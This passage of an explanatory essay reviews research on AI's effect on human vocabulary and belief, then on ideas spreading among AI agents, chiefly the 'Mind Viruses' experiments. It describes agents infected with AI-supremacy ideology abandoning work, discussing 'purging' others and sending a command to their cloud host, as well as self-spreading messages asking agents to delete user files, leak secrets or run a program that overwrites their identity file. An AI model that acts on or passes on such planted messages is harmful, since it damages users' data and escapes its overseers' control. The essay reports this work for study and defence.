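But the use of "delve" then declined. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts. The decline began around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was releasing a new free model. Speakers may have avoided the word out of embarrassment, or they may have come across it less often because later models use it less. Less conspicuous words typical of AI writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed common.

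An experiment by the same team shows how people might pick up such words. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% of participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People borrow words from one another to a similar extent. However, the experiment covered only a few minutes and measured word choice, not beliefs.

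Written style seems to be converging too. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies reporting less varied style on Reddit and in scientific writing. AI editing also makes it harder to infer an author's age, background or personality from their style. College essays written by AI vary less within social groups and disproportionately resemble those of well-off applicants.

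Sourati and colleagues suspect that perspectives and ways of reasoning are also converging, but their evidence is less direct. Much of it concerns the models, which tend to give mainstream opinions and represent a group by its average member. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also cites research in which no model was as conceptually diverse as a human population. If people adopt the models' narrow range of answers, their own beliefs could become less varied, but none of the studies described here followed users' beliefs long enough to find out whether this happens.

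### What could break the loop

A chatbot can also introduce people to ideas they would not otherwise encounter. For example, believers in conspiracy theories became less confident when a chatbot gave them counterevidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the growing diversity among GPT-3.5 users may reflect people discovering more uses for the model. They also found that occasional users raised more varied concepts the more they used the service, while the heaviest users raised less varied ones. But people who find a chatbot dull tend to leave, so the occasional users who stayed may have raised more varied concepts from the start.

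AI could also change who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that people can become less segregated by opinion when AI helps with their conversations. That would expose them to more disagreement, though people who mix more may also come to think more alike.

Information from outside the loop weakens it. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without imitating people. For instance, a developer can train a model to solve mathematics problems by checking its answers, and a wrong answer will fail the check however many people believe it. Few moral or political questions can be checked this way. The loop can also weaken when people notice its effects. Both speakers and OpenAI's models moved away from "delve" once people had noticed the word. A slant that nobody notices would not provoke the same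 reaction.

Rival models help only if they make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants in models from five families, perhaps because their developers had trained them on much of the same text.

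But a company can easily change a model's slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains a post, and tried it on 78 old posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported it and 4% opposed it. The imbalance largely disappeared when the researchers removed one of X's instructions, to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Gemma had shifted posts about abortion in the pro-choice direction. The two models were doing different tasks, and their opposite slants don't make either one accurate, but someone who used both would be more likely to notice that they disagreed.

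## Experiments on ideas that spread among AI agents

In Qiu and colleagues' loop, an idea passes from one model to the next through people. AI agents can also send ideas directly to each other, because companies now run them in teams and let them exchange messages online. Agents are convenient to study because a researcher can read everything an agent has stored, erase it and repeat the same interaction. Two results published in 2025 suggested that agents can develop shared habits that nobody gave them.

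### A letter that everyone chooses

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

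Agents settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference on their first turn. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked M 51% of the time on their first turn and 56% by their third. The preference came from how they responded to failed matches. Agents that had tried M and then Q without a match went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested only individual agents' first choices would have found no bias.

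Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. In similar experiments with people, committed members making up a quarter of the group were enough to change everyone's choice. Among agents, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), depending on the model and the letter. The agents in the group of 48 remembered three rounds instead of five, which may have made the group easier to change. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents gave up the weaker letter without any committed agents.

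A letter isn't a claim about the world, so no evidence could count against it. The game therefore tests transmission and conformity, and shows little about whether agents keep a belief after a correction.

### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic reported another kind of convergence in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's testing. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they could do what they liked. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with mutual thanks, Sanskrit words or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations the researchers analysed, on average 96 times in each.

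When the copies could end the conversation, they usually stopped before getting that far, after about seven turns in which they discussed consciousness and thanked each other. The spiritual themes also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role to perform. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this.

Nobody had introduced a spiritual idea, so neither copy needed to pick one up from the other. Interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton described the pattern as a sort of feedback loop. If both copies tend slightly towards such themes, each reply gives the other copy more of that material to continue. Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners likewise drift towards a bias their members share.

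### Six agents on a coding project

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted ideas among AI agents. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on, and they call those agents infected. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns. One had instructions to hold and spread an ideology, and could only send messages. The others could write code and files, message one another and keep a private memory file.

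Two of the ideologies, devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones called for AI to have supremacy over people or for one country to dominate the world.

At the end, the researchers warned the agents that they were about to lose their context, the text a model can read while it works, and gave them one more turn to write in their memory file. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that retold a story about whales only to pass it along scored 1. To score 3, an agent needed plans or arguments of its own. This usefully separates agents that adopt an idea from those that relay it. But the standard varied between ideologies. An agent that argued well for the moral standing of AI scored only 2 unless it also proposed specific protections, so the infection rates for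 different ideologies are hard to compare exactly.

Devotion to whales spread well. One group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although the agents had no email. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and discussed converting or "purging" the others. In one run out of 20, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it. More often, infected agents wrote files to preserve the ideology.

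How far the ideology spread depended heavily on which agents could message each other. When the first agent could message everyone, it did much of the converting itself. When it could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest, that colleague usually failed.

### How many contacts an idea needs

To study spread over longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had an infected agent meet a new one. The two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then both lost their context. If the new agent's files now contained the idea and directions to spread it, that agent went on to meet others. Each such step is called a hop. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at every hop and used the share that succeeded to estimate *p*, the probability that one meeting passes the idea on.

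If an infected agent meets *k* new agents, it infects *kp* of them on average. The number of newly infected agents grows from one hop to the next only if *kp* is more than 1, which means *k* must be more than 1/*p*. If *p* is 40%, each infected agent must meet more than 2.5 new agents on average. If each meets two, 100 infected agents infect 80, who infect 64, and only about 11 are newly infected at the tenth hop. If each meets three, the first 100 infect 120, who infect 144, and about 620 are newly infected at the tenth hop.

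An idea that grows on average can still die out by chance. If each agent has three contacts and the same 40% chance of passing the idea to each, an idea that starts in a single agent would die out about 56% of the time. Spread also slows as fewer uninfected agents remain.

The chance of success depended on where an agent stored the idea. Each agent had a memory file and an identity file, and the software inserted the identity file into the agent's instructions at each startup. Papadopoulos and colleagues copied this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. The table covers messages that asked agents to take an action. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

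| Where the infected agent kept the message | Share of infected agents | Meetings that infected the next agent | Meetings in which it failed to pass the message on | Contacts needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | More than 1.8 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | More than 5.9 |

Agents that had saved the message in an ordinary file often overlooked or ignored it after restarting. So when the idea failed to spread, the failure was usually in the agent that already had it rather than in the intended recipient.

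### Which agents passed messages on

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four messages, each meant to make agents take a different action, ranging from saving an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Their success rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed about the same. A fifth message, meant to make agents leak secrets, sometimes worked on Gemini but never on Haiku.

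| Model | Harmful ideology (AI supremacy) in the coding project | Messages asking for an action, in chains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

Sonnet agents resisted even when the researchers put the message in the first agent's identity file. That agent deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so with an empty identity file. GPT-5.4's results show that a capable model may not be resistant, and that a model that resists a harmful ideology may not resist a harmful action presented as routine maintenance.

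The researchers had developed the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which gives other models an advantage in resisting them. Sonnet still resisted when they tried to develop messages against it specifically. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Sonnet, and the other two were on its fellowship programme, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

Agents with a task were less likely to spread a message, apparently because infected agents became absorbed in files left over from their work and forgot to mention it, rather than because they judged it more critically. Agents with no task and an empty identity file were the most susceptible. A distinct personality did not protect agents against requests for action. For example, an agent told to talk like a pirate accepted such a request in pirate language. Telling agents that they were on a social network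 made them more suspicious and lowered the infection rate considerably.

### A short warning

The most effective defence was a one-paragraph warning in the agent's identity file that some agents carried self-spreading patterns of thought. It instructed the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. The warning completely stopped the action messages in the main test. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 new messages on warned Haiku agents, and none spread beyond one hop. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass the message on. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the message.

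Warnings and inoculation also help people, but they remove much less of the effect of misinformation. The agents' warning probably worked so well because it described the one feature these messages needed, a clear instruction to spread them. Messages without that instruction soon died out. The warning might not stop a message that spread in some other way. A developer would also need to know how often warned agents refuse legitimate requests, such as passing on a notice about a security fault.

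### What survived ten hops

For the ideologies, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured spread and content separately. An agent counted as infected if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, whether or not the original ideology was still there. They also asked infected agents questions designed to bring the ideology out. In one, they asked for help shutting down some outdated AI agents.

Many messages kept spreading while their ideology faded. A message about American dominance turned into one about agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent in the chain as a real mind. A message about AI supremacy took on the helpful, practical tone of OpenClaw's standard identity file. Counting infected agents at the tenth hop would therefore have overstated how well these ideologies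 survived.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents merged the message with their existing identities, and they reworded it, often making it more acceptable to similar agents. Both are forms of reconstruction, as Sperber would expect.

The ideologies that lasted did so mainly through exact copying. Their messages included an instruction for each agent to copy at least part of the text word for word, and agents that followed it kept the ideology mostly intact over many hops. The messages with requests for action also relied on exact copying, which explains why their success rates stayed steady.

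Both sides of the dispute about memes can therefore find support in the same experiment, because agents changed a message when they retold it in their own words but preserved it when they copied the text. Gabora contrasts cells, which copy DNA without interpreting it, with people, who rework ideas. An agent that copies a file and separately acts on its contents is more like the cell. But this is a fact about computer files, so it doesn't support Dawkins's claim that people copy ideas accurately enough for natural selection.

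The drift is also weaker evidence for attractors than it may seem. An attractor should make chains that began with different ideologies end up alike, as Perez and colleagues found when models repeatedly rewrote texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how far each ideology had faded, but not whether the chains were converging.

To look for natural selection, they ran the four action messages for 20 hops. All four survived. Two stayed close to the original, while the other two accumulated changes. One late version carried a growing list of the agents that had passed it on, like a chain letter. In a new test of 50 meetings each, some altered versions infected more agents than the originals. That could be the beginning of adaptation, but the test was small. If two versions both had a true success rate of 55%, chance alone would typically make their results differ by around 10 percentage points.

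### The language of resonance and persistence

The messages had a recognisable style that had little to do with whales or national dominance. They referred to resonance, echoes and nodes, order and protocols, and memories that must outlast an erased context. Papadopoulos and colleagues note similar themes in Lopez's Spiral Personas and in the conversations between copies of Claude. This may be because such language helps ideas spread, so messages that use it survive.

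They tested this by having the language model that had written the messages write new ones that had not gone through selection, once with the original request and once with a version that said less about memory and lost context. If the themes had become common because they help messages spread, those themes should have been more common in the successful messages than in the new ones.

| Theme | New messages, reworded request | New messages, original request | Successful messages |
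|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming unity or convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Selection had barely raised any of these figures and had sharply reduced the last one. Most of the style evidently came from the model that wrote the messages, and some of the talk of persistence came from the wording of the request. When the researchers asked five other models for self-spreading messages, four also used many of these themes, but Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

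The themes may still help a little. When the researchers removed them, the harmful ideologies generally spread less well, but a message about American dominance spread better, and the messages asking for actions spread about as well on average. The researchers also strengthened the pattern of activity that corresponded to the themes inside two models, and the models then contacted other agents more often. But that pattern may also have represented instructions to spread the message, and strengthening those would produce the same result. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the themes help somewhat but aren't necessary, and they don't know why models associate them with spreading ideas.

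### From direct messages to a social network

In the chains, each agent had one partner and often nothing else to do. To test a more crowded setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of a social network for agents and filled it with posts by six other agents. For the idea to spread there, an infected agent had to write a post, and a new agent had to read it, save the idea and later write its own post.

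No message infected an agent at the second hop, even when the content was harmless and the agents had empty identity files. Some posts infected their first reader, but that reader's own post mixed the message with the philosophical talk already on the site, and the next reader ignored it. The researchers had some success only with a method closer to an ordinary computer virus. A post only had to persuade agents to run a program, which then replaced their identity file and did the copying. This method worked over one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not test further hops.

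This imitated a real network, Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit that launched in January 2026. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds only about 185,000 active ones and says some of them may have been people.

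*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and reported that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them. The convergence fits the results of Ashery and colleagues' naming game. But owners can tell their agents what to post, so a norm on Moltbook may have come from people. Papadopoulos and colleagues, citing *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), say that people running bots seem to drive much of the site's apparently spontaneous behaviour.

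A search of about 700,000 Moltbook posts for attempts at self-spreading messages found around 2,000, by some 400 authors. In nearly every case, one account or a few had written most of the related posts. The largest campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and to copy the invitation into their future posts. Seven accounts posted at the same steady rate, and some other agents complied. When the seven stopped, so did the others, which suggests that the request spread no further than the agents that got it directly from the seven.

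A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to spreading by itself. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. The religion had also become popular among people online, so some agents may have learned of it from their owners. The search for such ideas relied on obvious phrases, such as requests to repost, and would have missed a subtler idea.

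Papadopoulos and colleagues think the danger is limited for now. An attacker who takes over one agent on a shared computer can often reach everything there without infecting the others, and on a social network, posting spam is easier than infecting agents. They expect the risk to grow if companies give agents separate permissions, because an attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach the one that controls something valuable.

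### Why agents are poor stand-ins for people

In these experiments, an agent's long-term memory is a file. Another agent can persuade the agent to replace the file, a program can overwrite it, and a researcher can restore the old version. People have no such file, and their memories of an idea fade and change even if nobody interferes. A person can also be unable to forget a slogan they dislike, whereas an agent that deletes a message and loses its context retains nothing of the message.

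Agents' stated opinions are also a poor guide to how persuasion affects them. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a controversial subject and then gave them an unrelated task. Agents running one small model took 56% longer on web research afterwards and visited 16% more sites than in a baseline condition. But how easily agents changed their opinion did not reliably predict how much their later work changed. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its opinion and kept the new one in 87% of trials when the researchers used no particular persuasive tactic, more often than with any of the five tactics they tried. Opinions that change this easily are a poor model of convictions that people have held for years.

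Many agents are also copies of one model. Every group in the naming game was made up of copies, and most of the mind virus chains used only Haiku or only Gemini. A message that works on one copy will usually work on the next, so its chance of success stays the same along the chain. In a human population, an idea soon reaches people with other interests, loyalties and reasons for doubt. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideologies to survive less easily among more varied agents. Uniformity also makes defence easier, since a warning that protects one copy should protect them all.
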